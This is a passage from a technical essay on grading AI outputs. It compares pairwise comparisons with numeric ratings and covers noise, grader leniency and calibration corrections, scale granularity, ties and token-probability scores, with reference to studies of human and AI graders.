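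Shah and colleagues tested five such arrangements on Mechanical Turk, with 140 workers on each of three tasks. The round robin had the smallest errors and the chain the largest, as their theory predicts. They also conjectured a formula for how the error depends on the chosen pairs. Lee and Courtade confirmed one direction of it in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*. Choosing each pair based on earlier answers, as sorting methods do, can save comparisons when quality varies widely, but it helps less when all the outputs are close in quality.

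Thurstone's model may be wrong. *Learning From People* (Shah, 2017) cites experiments in psychology and economics in which models of this kind fit people's choices poorly. Shah prefers a weaker assumption: if A ranks above B, then A is at least as likely as B to beat any third output. This allows some pairs to be much noisier than others with the same gap in quality. In that case, no single value of t describes the grader, and 1.34s is at best an average over many kinds of pair.

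### When repeated ratings don't average out

The most important assumption behind the figure of 0.21s is that the errors in an output's 9.5 ratings are independent, which is unlikely if one grader gives them all. Graders tend to repeat their mistakes in ratings, as they do in comparisons, and may also remember the first score and give it again.

Suppose half of the error variance recurs whenever the same grader rates the same output. After 9.5 ratings, the estimated difference between two outputs has a variance of about 1.1s, five times the figure used above, and more ratings can't bring it below s. If the grader is an AI model run without randomness, a second rating of the same output adds no information.

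Repetition is less of a problem in a round robin because the grader judges 190 different pairs, rather than rating the same 20 outputs repeatedly. If the grader misjudges A only when it is next to B, A's other 18 comparisons reduce the mistake's effect on its ranking. But a mistake about A itself, such as overlooking a false claim, favours A in all 19 comparisons, so a round robin can't remove it any more than repeated ratings can.

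Using several graders helps with mistakes that only some of them make, but not with mistakes they all share, such as believing the same false claim. When Marcus and colleagues collected ten ratings per square instead of five, the order hardly improved, which suggests that much of the remaining error was the kind that averaging doesn't remove. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that an AI grader's scores varied a lot when it scored the same outputs repeatedly, and averaging does reduce that part of the error.

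A budget of 190 ratings is therefore best divided among nine or ten graders who each rate all 20 outputs once. If only one grader is available, a few repeated ratings will show whether more are worth collecting.

### A pilot to measure the noise

Shah and colleagues advise developers to estimate the noise in both formats from a small sample before choosing one. The pilot that Marcus and colleagues used checks whether the two formats give the same order, but it doesn't measure s and t separately. The following one does:

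1. Choose 20 outputs that are typical of the job, including several of similar quality.
2. Have ten graders rate every output separately, in random order, on the finest scale they can use comfortably.
3. Subtract each grader's average score, so that general leniency doesn't count as noise. The remaining variance among the scores for the same output, averaged over all the outputs, estimates s.
4. Have ten other graders compare the pairs, showing each pair in both orders equally often.
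5. Fit one set of qualities to the ratings and comparisons together. The ratings determine the units, and the share of wins at each gap in quality then determines t.
6. Ask some graders to repeat a quarter of their judgments a few days later. If their own scores vary much less than the scores of different graders do, extra ratings from the same person will add little.
7. Record the time or tokens for each judgment in both formats.

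The developer then multiplies t/s by the cost of a comparison relative to a rating. Comparisons are the better choice if the result is clearly below 1.34, and ratings are better if it is clearly above. Step 5 only works if graders mean the same thing by quality in both formats.

If the developer already knows the correct order of some pairs, for example because experts have studied them at length, a simpler test is enough. Graders rate both outputs of a pair at different times, and the developer counts how often the ratings put them in the right order. Other graders compare the same pairs directly. The table shows how accurate the direct comparisons must be to be worth making, for 20 outputs and pairs of similar difficulty.

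| Accuracy of derived comparisons | Accuracy needed, counting judgments | Accuracy needed, counting outputs read |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 67% |
| 70% | 74% | 82% |
| 80% | 85% | 93% |

The developer should group the pairs by difficulty, because the same average over easy and hard pairs can result from very different noise levels. A small pilot also can't reliably detect small differences. Reliably telling 70% from 74% takes about 2,000 derived and 2,000 direct comparisons, while telling 70% from 82% takes about 200 of each.

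## Graders who use the same scale differently

The break-even figures for noise are based on the assumption that every grader means the same thing by a 4. When some graders are more lenient than others, the order of the outputs can depend on who rated which one.

### Four kinds of miscalibration

Suppose a reference grader gives three outputs a 2, a 3 and a 4 on a five-point scale that allows half points. The table shows how other graders might distort these scores.

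| Distortion | Scores instead of 2, 3 and 4 | Can it misorder outputs that one grader rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 3, 4, 5 | No |
| Stretch | 2.5, 3, 3.5 (keeps to the middle) or 1, 3, 5 (prefers the extremes) | No |
| Arbitrary increasing distortion | 2, 4, 4.5 | No |
| Drift | 2, 3, 4 in the morning, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 in the afternoon | Yes |

Researchers who study exam marking call a grader's tendency to give low scores "severity" and a tendency to score near the middle of the scale "centrality". Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, warn that both can distort comparisons between AI systems. Centrality makes systems look more alike than they are, and severity makes a system look worse if harsh graders happened to score it.

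The grader in the third row gives at least a 4 to anything acceptable and hardly distinguishes between outputs above that level. Adding or multiplying by a constant can't turn these scores back into 2, 3 and 4. Drift is the only distortion in the table that affects a grader working alone, because an output rated in the morning gets half a point more than an equally good one rated in the afternoon.

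### How one point reverses two outputs

A strict grader would give output A a 4 and output B a 3.5. A lenient grader adds one point to everything and would give them a 5 and a 4.5. If the strict grader rates only A and the lenient one rates only B, the scores are 4 and 4.5, and B wrongly ranks first. If they swap outputs, the scores are 5 and 3.5, so the order is right but the gap is three times too large. The error disappears when the same grader rates both outputs.

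On a whole-point scale, a one-point shift turns a one-point gap into a tie, and a two-point shift reverses it.

### Who should rate what

The simplest protection is to have one grader rate every output. Alternatively, every grader can rate every output, and the developer can average the scores. Each output then receives the same mixture of leniency and strictness. If the graders agree on the order of the outputs, the average preserves that order, apart from noise and ties, however unevenly each grader stretches or compresses the scale.

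Landesberg notes that best-of-n selection depends only on the order of answers within each prompt. Different graders can therefore handle different prompts, as long as one grader rates all the answers to each prompt. Training a reward model directly on those ratings is riskier, because a grader's leniency shifts all the ratings for a prompt, which is the kind of per-prompt offset that Lee and colleagues analysed.

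When graders split the outputs for one ranking, their assignments should overlap. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five graders per output but add that repeated ratings alone are not enough. Suppose two graders both rate outputs 1 to 30, and two others both rate outputs 31 to 60. Every output has two ratings, but if outputs 31 to 60 score higher, you can't tell from the data whether they are better or their graders are more lenient. To find out, graders from both pairs have to rate some of the same outputs.

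Random assignment is the weakest protection. It stops anyone from systematically sending the best outputs to the most lenient grader, but it makes the batches equal in quality only on average. If output quality has a standard deviation of one point, the average quality of a random batch of five typically differs from the overall average by 0.45 points, compared with 0.11 points for a batch of 80.

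A grader's standard can also drift over time. Each grader should see the outputs in random order, so that drift doesn't consistently favour one system, and should re-rate a few early outputs at the end.

### Subtracting each grader's average

The most common correction, called centring, takes three steps:

1. Calculate the average of each grader's scores.
2. Subtract it from every score that grader gave.
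3. Order all the outputs by the results.

The table shows it applied to six outputs, again with a strict grader who gives the true scores and a lenient one who adds a point. The two cases differ only in which grader rates which outputs.

| Output | True score | Mixed batches: score | After centring | Unequal batches: score | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 (strict) | +1.33 | 5 (lenient) | +0.50 |
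| B | 3.5 | 4.5 (lenient) | +0.83 | 4.5 (lenient) | 0.00 |
| C | 3 | 3 (strict) | +0.33 | 4 (lenient) | −0.50 |
| D | 2.5 | 3.5 (lenient) | −0.17 | 2.5 (strict) | +0.67 |
| E | 2 | 3 (lenient) | −0.67 | 2 (strict) | +0.17 |
| F | 1 | 1 (strict) | −1.67 | 1 (strict) | −0.83 |

With mixed batches, the raw scores rank B above A and D above C, and tie C with E. Both batches have the same average quality, so centring removes exactly the lenient grader's extra point and restores the true order.

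With unequal batches, the lenient grader happens to receive the three best outputs. The raw scores are in the right order, but centring removes the whole difference between the two averages, as if it were all due to leniency. D, the fourth-best output, moves to first place, and five of the 15 pairs are reversed.

How often this happens depends on the size of the batches. If each grader rates k random outputs and the only distortion is a shift, centring improves the order on average only when

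(spread of leniency among graders) > (spread of one grader's scores) / √(k − 1)

where both spreads are standard deviations. If a grader's scores typically vary by one point, leniency has to vary by more than half a point for centring to help with batches of five, but only by 0.11 points with batches of 80.

Both batch sizes occur in practice. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) simulates grant reviewing at the Swiss National Science Foundation with 80 proposals per reviewer, and a computer science conference with five papers per reviewer. It models a score as the sum of true quality, the reviewer's offset and noise, as the foundation itself does. Fitting this model amounts to partial centring. If leniency varies by half a point and scores by one point, the best correction removes about 95% of a grader's deviation from the overall average when the grader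 scores 80 outputs, but only 56% when the grader scores five.

Full centring has failed in practice. John Langford, a program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, reported that normalizing reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful". This was probably largely because each reviewer scored only a few papers.

### Standardizing

Standardizing also divides each centred score by the standard deviation of that grader's scores, which corrects for differences between graders in spread as well as in average. A grader who uses only 3 and 4 then counts as much as one who uses the whole scale.

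This correction needs even more data. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) includes it in a simulation where each reviewer scores three papers. A standard deviation from three normally distributed scores is below 0.23 times its true value in 5% of batches and above 1.73 times in another 5%. If all three scores are equal, the formula divides by zero. Standardizing also removes real differences between batches. If a grader receives three nearly identical outputs, standardizing magnifies their tiny differences until they look as large as another grader's gap between excellent and terrible. The same paper considers estimating each reviewer's habits from earlier conferences instead, which avoids the small batches but assumes that those habits don't change between conferences.

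### Shared reference examples

Giving several graders the same outputs separates leniency from quality directly. In the example with unequal batches, suppose the strict grader also rates C and gives it a 3, where the lenient grader gave a 4. The lenient grader's scores are then shifted up by one point, and subtracting that point from them keeps the correct order. Measuring a stretch takes at least two shared outputs of different quality. Real ratings are noisy, so graders need to share more outputs than this. If the noise in a rating is half a point, ten shared outputs measure the difference in leniency between two graders to within about 0.22 points.

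*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this correction on 12 AI graders that scored 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient grader averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the strictest averaged 189 below. Sunkavalli estimated each correction from essays with human marks and tested it on other essays.

| Correction | Reference essays | Typical error, in points |
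|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract a constant | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract a constant | 100 | 160 |
| Fit a straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Match percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Ten reference essays achieved most of the possible improvement. The straight line, which also corrects a stretch, was not clearly better than the constant. Matching percentiles, which replaces each score with the human mark at the same rank, can correct any increasing distortion in principle, but it overfitted the 100 essays. Most of the error remained after every correction, because the AI graders disagreed with the human marks about individual essays. (The human marks themselves contain some error.)

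Adding a constant to a grader's scores does not always correct them. On two of four sets of English essays, the AI graders compressed the scale, scoring weak essays too high and strong ones too low. On one set they didn't, and on another they stretched it. Strictness also depended on the task. When asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, some graders became stricter or more lenient by more than half a standard deviation of the human marks. Reference examples should therefore come from the same task, use the same instructions and cover the full range of quality.

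AI graders drift when their providers update them, often by a lot, and this makes old reference scores useless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Rescoring the same 20 essays after an update would detect four of the five version changes in the study at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, of 19 points, took about 100 essays to detect reliably.

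### Models with thresholds for each grader

The corrections above treat the gap between a 2 and a 3 as equal to the gap between a 4 and a 5. Ordinal models drop that assumption and estimate how good an output has to be to reach each level. In the many-facet Rasch model, the version for a single question is:

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = θ − ρ − τ(k)

Here θ is the output's latent quality, ρ is the grader's strictness, and τ(k) is the threshold for moving up to level k. If an output has θ = 1 and the threshold between 3 and 4 is τ(4) = 0.5, a grader of average strictness (ρ = 0) is 1.65 times as likely to give it a 4 as a 3. A strict grader with ρ = 1 is only 0.61 times as likely to give it a 4 as a 3.

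Software finds the parameter values that make the observed ratings most probable, and the developer orders the outputs by θ. Giving each grader a separate set of thresholds also accounts for differences in how much of the scale graders use, since a grader who avoids the extremes has outer thresholds that are unusually far apart.

The graded response model instead describes the chance of reaching level k or higher:

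P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β(k))))

The thresholds are now β(k), and α measures how sharply the scores respond to quality. An erratic grader has a low α and gets less weight.

These models also need overlapping assignments. If every grader rates every output, the Rasch model gives the same order as adding up the scores, so it helps only when assignments are incomplete. Estimating separate thresholds for each grader also takes a lot of data. With 15 graders and seven levels, there are 90 numbers to estimate for the graders alone, and the data can't determine the threshold for a level that a grader never uses. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes the standard Rasch model for assuming that all graders are equally consistent and that their strictness doesn't change over time, which makes the model fail when graders drift.

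Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the version with separate thresholds to 6,312 ratings of news summaries, which OpenAI had collected from 15 people. T5, a model trained on ordinary examples, had the highest average score of the AI systems. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of the two had received many of its ratings from severe graders, including one who strongly favoured the middle of the scale.

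However, the new ranking is uncertain. The researchers fitted a separate model for each system because a joint model didn't work with these data. Strictness in each model is relative to the graders of that system, so the results for different systems may not be on the same scale. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

### When the distortion could be anything

Every correction so far assumes something about the form of the distortion. Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021), in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, relax this requirement somewhat. Under mild assumptions and without noise, their method corrects shifts and stretches perfectly. It also gives competitive results for other distortions.

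Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, assume only that each grader gives better outputs higher scores. Many researchers believed that badly calibrated scores contain no information beyond each grader's own ranking. In the paper's setup, two outputs are randomly assigned to two graders, one each. Neither grader can rank the outputs, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess which is better.

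Wang and Shah prove that the scores still help. In the example of A and B, one assignment gives scores of 4 and 4.5, so B leads by 0.5. The other gives 5 and 3.5, so A leads by 1.5. However the graders distort their scores, A's lead in one assignment is larger than B's lead in the other. This is because A's score minus B's, added up over both assignments, equals the strict grader's preference for A over B plus the lenient grader's, and both are positive. A larger gap is therefore stronger evidence that the output with the higher score is better.

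Their method picks the output with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(gap)) / 2

where w rises with the gap from 0 towards 1, for example w(gap) = gap / (1 + gap). When B leads by 0.5, the method wrongly picks B two times out of three. When A leads by 1.5, it correctly picks A 80% of the time. Overall it is right 57% of the time, while always picking the higher score is right 50% of the time.

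The method has to be random. A fixed rule that treated small gaps as unreliable would always be right in this example, but it would fail with two well-calibrated graders and outputs of similar quality. Wang and Shah prove that every fixed rule does no better than guessing in some cases. Collecting more ratings doesn't fix the usual rules, because one sufficiently biased grader can determine which output has the higher average, however many others take part. Applying the random method to pairs of scores and taking a majority vote always does better than guessing.

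The advantage is small. In a simulation where one grader's bias was as large as the whole range of quality, the method made 9% fewer errors than guessing, so it was right about 54.5% of the time. The method also loses accuracy when graders are perfectly calibrated. It was then right only about 62% of the time, while picking the higher score would always have been right.

Wang and Shah extend the method to longer lists in which each grader scores two outputs. The extended method starts with an order that agrees with every grader's own comparison, then uses scores from different graders to settle some neighbouring pairs that the comparisons leave open. If all true orders are equally likely beforehand, it beats any method that uses only the comparisons. The gain shrinks as the list grows, because the method only swaps neighbours.

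The theory assumes careful graders, such as peer reviewers, and scores fine enough to separate any two outputs. On a coarse scale, the two graders may give A and B the same score, which can eliminate the advantage of using scores. The result disproves the claim that miscalibrated scores are useful only for the order they imply, but a developer who can have the same grader rate both outputs should do that instead.

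### What comparisons avoid

A grader who scores every output higher, spreads scores more widely, or distorts the scale in any other way that preserves order will still prefer the same output in each pair. Changes in a grader's standards over time matter little because the grader judges both outputs at about the same time. Comparisons therefore need no correction for leniency, even if every pair goes to a different grader.

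Some calibration problems return when pairwise comparisons let graders do more than pick the better output. One grader's "slightly better" may be another's "much better", and some graders call ties more readily than others.

No format removes differences in taste between graders. When graders with different priorities compare different pairs, the combined results can place A above B, B above C, and C above A, even though each grader is consistent. Correcting ratings for leniency can't resolve this kind of disagreement either.

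### What these models show about AI graders

Sunkavalli's 12 graders differed by up to 219 points in average score, yet their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so a developer who selects graders by correlation won't notice the difference in averages. This difference doesn't affect the order of outputs if one AI grader scores them all, but it can reverse the order if a project uses several models as graders or switches versions partway through.

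In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used the graded response model to test whether trivial changes to the instructions alter how seven AI graders use the scale. They added typos or line breaks, or replaced a few words with synonyms, and estimated separate thresholds for each version. No grader was stable on every criterion. Ratings of summaries changed least, while ratings of images changed a great deal, even though the image graders separated outputs reliably when the wording was fixed. A developer who changes a grader's instructions, even slightly, should therefore not assume that it still uses the scale the same way.

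They then compared the AI graders with people. Some graders never used the lowest levels, so their thresholds weren't comparable, and the comparison relied on the estimated quality of each output. In their summarization example, estimated quality rose steadily with the human score, which suggests that the grader and the people judged quality similarly but used different scales, so rescaling may help. In an image-editing example, estimated quality sometimes fell as the human score rose, and no rescaling that keeps the outputs in the same order can fix that. Even on the text tasks, correlations with human scores for individual outputs were only about 0.2 to 0.5, so rescaling would leave much of the disagreement in place.

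An AI grader's strictness may also depend on what it is rating. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine AI models on a scale based on human ratings of hate speech. All nine rated comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. The AI ratings alone put the comments in nearly the same order as the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But strictness varied with the group a comment targeted, and in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, it differed significantly from the model's general level. All nine models judged comments about Muslims more harshly than their general level predicted. Subtracting one number per grader would still leave those comments rated too hateful relative to others, and pairwise comparisons between comments about different groups could have the same bias.

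In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) measured how much disagreement remains after correcting for strictness. They fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 summaries and another to ratings of the same summaries by 17 small open-weight AI models. The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.37. The usual adjustment for noise raises this to about 0.41, so noise explains little of the disagreement. The rank correlation was 0.69 when they used only the three human experts and the seven larger models.

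The AI ratings differed most from the model's predictions on factual consistency, and the human ratings differed most on coherence. Pairwise comparisons by the same AI graders would probably be unreliable on factual consistency too, because the grader has to check summaries against their sources in either format.

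## The number of levels on the scale and the ties it leaves

Even a perfectly calibrated grader has to round each output's quality to one of the levels on the scale, which leaves ties. Supporters of ratings hope to separate the tied outputs by averaging several ratings, but whether this works depends on the noise in the ratings.

### When averaging undoes rounding

Suppose two outputs have qualities of 3.1 and 3.3, and each grader rounds the quality they perceive to a whole number. If graders perceive quality exactly, both outputs always get a 3, however many graders rate them. If their perception has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the better output still gets a 4 only about 2% of the time, and the other almost never does.

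With a standard deviation of 0.5, the better output gets at least a 4 in 35% of ratings and the other does in 21%. Over many ratings, their averages approach about 3.3 and 3.1, so rounding no longer hides the difference. But single ratings now vary so much that the expected gap between the averages reaches twice its standard error only after about 67 ratings of each output.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that one rating of each output ties | Ratings of each needed, whole numbers | Ratings of each needed, exact scores |
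|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | about 126,000 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 173 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 33 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 67 | 50 |

Some noise therefore helps a coarse scale, because it pushes the better output over the boundary more often. In this example, noise of about 0.2 is best. Coarse scales waste the most information when graders are careful. As the last column shows, rounding adds only a third to the number of ratings a noisy grader needs, but a careful grader with noise of 0.1 needs 173 ratings instead of two.

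Noise helps in this way only if it varies from one rating to the next, but differences in leniency between graders can have the same effect. If one grader gives a 4 to anything above 3.2 and another to anything above 3.6, their average separates the two outputs. Miscalibration can therefore be useful when every grader rates every output.

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each of 1,753 prompts from 1 to 10. The grader's task was to give the correct answer the highest score. With one score per answer, 20.4% of prompts ended in a tie and the grader succeeded on 71.7%. Averaging eight scores per answer cut the ties to 4.5% and raised the success rate to 81.5%, at five times the cost. Averaging three scores produced most of the gain.

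That improvement is partly due to the scoring rule, which counts every tie as a failure. If the grader had broken ties at random, a single score per answer could have succeeded on up to 82% of prompts, and the average of eight scores on up to 84%. A developer who breaks ties at random should expect to gain less than ten points.

### How many levels graders really use

Adding levels to the scale seems simpler than collecting more ratings, but graders may not use them. The effective number of levels measures this. If p(k) is the share of outputs that receive score k, it equals

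1 / Σ p(k)²

The chance that two randomly chosen outputs tie is the sum of the squared shares of outputs at each level. The reciprocal of that sum is 5 if a grader uses all five levels equally often, and 2.4 in the earlier example where 60% of outputs get a 4 and 2% get a 1.

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, used this measure to compare five ways of questioning AI graders. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-30B each judge 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts, about four per prompt. In three formats, the grader judged one response at a time by accepting or rejecting it, rating it from 1 to 5, or scoring it from 0 to 100. In the other two, it compared each response with a fixed reference, or compared every pair of responses to the same prompt in a tournament. GPT-4 scores that came with the dataset served as the standard.

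The first two columns below give the range over the three graders. The others are for DeepSeek.

| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for first place | τ-b | τ-a | Top choice matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 0.548 | 0.222 | 50.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 0.527 | 0.344 | 58.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 0.515 | 0.384 | 60.7% |
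| Fixed reference | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 0.401 | 0.315 | 52.6% |
| Tournament | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 0.336 | 0.304 | 54.4% |

The scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to only 7 to 10 equally used levels, about two to three times the equivalent number for the 5-point scale. Each grader used no more than 37 of the 101 possible scores, mostly multiples of five, and four scores (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70% of DeepSeek's ratings. The finer scale still raised the share of prompts on which DeepSeek agreed with GPT-4 about the best response, by 2.5 percentage points over the 5-point scale and by ten over accepting or rejecting. Picking a response at random would have matched GPT-4 on 35.7% of prompts.

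Breaking more ties doesn't always improve the order, though. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 AI graders score pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, first from 1 to 5 and then from 1 to 10. Averaged over the graders, the longer scale reduced ties from 53% of pairs to 36%. If the remaining ties are broken at random, agreement with GPT-4's preferences rises only from 60.4% to 61.0%. The pairs that the longer scale separated came out in the right order barely more often than chance. Results varied by grader, with Llama 3 70B gaining about three points and Qwen2.5 70B losing half a point. These graders drew their scores with some randomness, so part of the extra resolution was probably noise. Gondara and colleagues instead took the most likely answer each time.

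### Why tau-b favours coarse scales

In the table, the accept-or-reject scale ranks first by τ-b and last by τ-a. A grader with only two verdicts leaves many pairs tied. Because τ-b penalizes ties less than τ-a does, the few pairs the grader does order raise its τ-b score a great deal.

Neither version of tau shows where the ties are. A grader who accepts the two best of three outputs and rejects the third gets the same τ-a and τ-b as the grader who gave scores of 5, 4 and 4 in the earlier example. But a developer who uses the scores always picks the best output, while one who uses the accept/reject verdicts picks it only half the time. For best-of-n selection, a developer should measure how often the top choice is right. Landesberg found that ties for first place are common there even with graders such as GPT-5, although a direct comparison can break many of them.

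### A tournament with fixed positions

The tournament had by far the fewest ties but agreed with GPT-4 less than ratings did. The lower agreement is not strong evidence against comparisons, because the tournament was unfair. It compared each pair only once, in the order the dataset listed the responses, so the first response on the list was always shown as A and the last always as B.

DeepSeek and Qwen leaned slightly towards B, and Nemotron strongly towards A. With four responses per prompt, each position should win about a quarter of the time if order doesn't matter, but DeepSeek chose the last response for 44.6% of those prompts and Nemotron chose the first for 67.5%. When the graders compared a response with an identical copy, DeepSeek and Qwen called a tie at least 95% of the time, and Nemotron 42% of the time.

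The low scores are therefore at least partly due to position bias, and the experiment doesn't show how well a tournament would have done if it had presented each pair in both orders.

### Sixty-six trained models

To see whether the format matters for training, Gondara and colleagues used DeepSeek's scores to select data for a small model, Qwen3-4B. They kept the top-scoring response to each prompt, breaking ties at random, and then selected the best 10%, 25% or 50% of those. They also selected responses at random and by length, and trained each version three times. Including three models trained on all the data, they trained 66 models. Four other AI graders compared the models' answers to 300 new prompts against strong reference answers.

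Selecting half the data by ratings from 1 to 5 produced better models than random selection according to all four graders, with win rates 5 to 11 points higher. The 0-to-100 scores and the fixed reference also beat random selection every time. But no format beat another according to more than one grader.

The formats may still differ in quality, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 points, and its confidence intervals excluded only differences larger than 6 to 11 points, depending on the grader. One format could be better than another by about as much as ratings beat random selection. Accepting or rejecting also did worse than the 5-point scale in all 12 combinations of grader and amount of data, but this is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, because the four graders judged the same models.

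The formats selected very different data. When each kept 10%, pairs of formats shared on average only about 2% of their combined selections. If such different data produce similar models, many of the responses were probably good enough to train on, and their exact order may not have mattered much. This fits the case for ratings in *DataMan*, where the selector only needs acceptable documents, but it is weak evidence about uses that depend on finding the single best output.

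### Agreement on scores and agreement on order

Other studies compare scales by how closely AI scores match human scores, which is different from whether the scores recover the right order. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six AI models rate 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement between the average human and average AI scores with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if the two sets of scores are identical. Agreement was highest for 0 to 5, at 0.853, followed by 0.840 for 0 to 100 and 0.805 for 0 to 10.

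The intraclass correlation is lower when a grader is more lenient than people are, even if both put the outputs in the same order. If people give three outputs a 1, 2 and 3 and an AI grader gives them a 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is only 0.67. So the 0-to-5 scale could have the highest correlation without producing the best order.

The experiment also doesn't show that six levels are better than 101, because raters could use fractions on every scale. Someone using the shortest scale could give a 3.7. Li and colleagues allowed fractions to isolate the effect of the numerical range.

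Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied the number of levels in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* and found a small advantage for finer scales. Ten reasoning models rated how positive or how toxic sentences were. After conversion to a 1-to-7 scale, their scores differed from the average human rating by 0.44 points on the two finer scales (0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100) and by 0.55 on the two seven-level scales. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because a seven-level score can't match a human average that falls between whole numbers. The labels also mattered, even when the number of levels was the same. The models overrated toxicity on the scale from −3 to 3, perhaps because they treated 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint.

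Exact agreement between graders is an even less suitable test, because identical scores become rarer as a scale gains levels, even if the order is just as good. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use long-term memories, uses a 5-point scale partly because three AI graders gave identical scores to 40% of 30 samples on it, compared with 13% on a 10-point scale. But the spread of the graders' scores, relative to the length of the scale, rose only from 0.073 on the 5-point scale to 0.088 on the 10-point scale.

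### Human graders

The evidence on how many levels people can use is mixed. *PersistBench* cites survey research from 2000 and 2014 that favours five-point scales in some settings. Li and colleagues cite studies in which human ratings of generated text were more consistent on finer scales than on coarse or two-level ones.

Their own 12 raters were about equally reliable on all three scales. The reliability of the panel's average score was 0.957 for 0 to 5, 0.941 for 0 to 10 and 0.953 for 0 to 100, which corresponds to about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single rater. The drop on the 0 to 10 scale came almost entirely from the six men, whose reliability fell from 0.904 to 0.836, while the six women's stayed at 0.93. A drop that depends on half of a small panel is a poor reason to avoid 10-point scales. The similar reliabilities across the three scales do suggest that a wider scale doesn't by itself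 make people more consistent.

Another way to get finer feedback is to ask more questions about each output. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, compared coarse and fine-grained feedback on generated images. The coarse feedback was an overall rating from 1 to 4, averaged over nine people, so it could take 28 different values. The fine-grained feedback added an AI model's scores on up to 12 attributes, such as whether an image was distorted or matched the objects in the prompt.

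Reward models trained only on the overall ratings predicted human judgments better, even before counting the cost of the extra scores. In a second experiment, a simple rule based on three known attributes decided which images were good. This time, a reward model trained on those attributes did better than one trained on the overall verdict, while one trained on the wrong attributes did much worse. Extra questions can therefore help separate tied outputs, but only if they concern the attributes that make one output better than another. Neither experiment shows whether a 7-point scale is better than a 4-point one.

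### Reading a score from token probabilities

AI graders can give fractional scores without repeated ratings. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A developer can multiply each level by its probability and add up the results to get the expected score.

Suppose a grader gives each of two answers a 60% probability of scoring 4. It gives the first answer a 30% probability of scoring 5 and a 10% probability of scoring 3, and reverses these for the second. Using only the most likely score ties the answers at 4, but their expected scores are 4.2 and 3.8. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason why an AI grader's scores contradict its comparisons.

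The average of many randomly drawn scores would approach the expected score, which takes only one call to compute. In the rounding example, using the expected score would avoid dozens of repeated ratings, provided that the grader's probabilities reflect quality.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the mean of a judge's score distribution was more accurate than its most likely score in 92 of 120 tests. When GPT-4o rated single answers from 1 to 9, using the mean raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%, counting a tie as half right. The most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the means put 72% of those pairs in the right order, which accounts for nearly all of the gain. With 99 levels instead of nine, ties between the most likely scores rose to 20% of pairs, and the accuracy of the mean fell slightly, to 86.7%.

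The same method works for yes-or-no questions. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which turns a two-level verdict into a continuous score. Girrbach and colleagues found that such scores generally cluster near 0 and 1, but the scores can still be useful for ordering outputs when they do.

To compute an expected score, the developer needs an interface that returns token probabilities, and some return only the 20 most likely tokens. Reasoning before scoring also narrows the spread of those probabilities. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before its score, the typical spread of its scores fell from 10% of the scale to 4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracy of the expected score fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. By the time the model gives a score, its explanation has usually settled on one line of argument, so a developer who wants reasoning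 may have to average the scores from several separate explanations.

The third problem is that some models' probabilities are misleading. Girrbach and colleagues had graders order 22 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and compared their rankings with a GPT-5 model's. Expected scores raised the rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B, but lowered it from 0.40 to −0.15 for Qwen3 14B. A developer should therefore test the method on outputs whose order is known. Using the written scores too may help. With *JudgeMoE* (2026), which combines AI judgments, the average rank correlation was 0.263 from written scores, 0.310 from probability-based scores and 0.367 from both.

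### Graded comparisons

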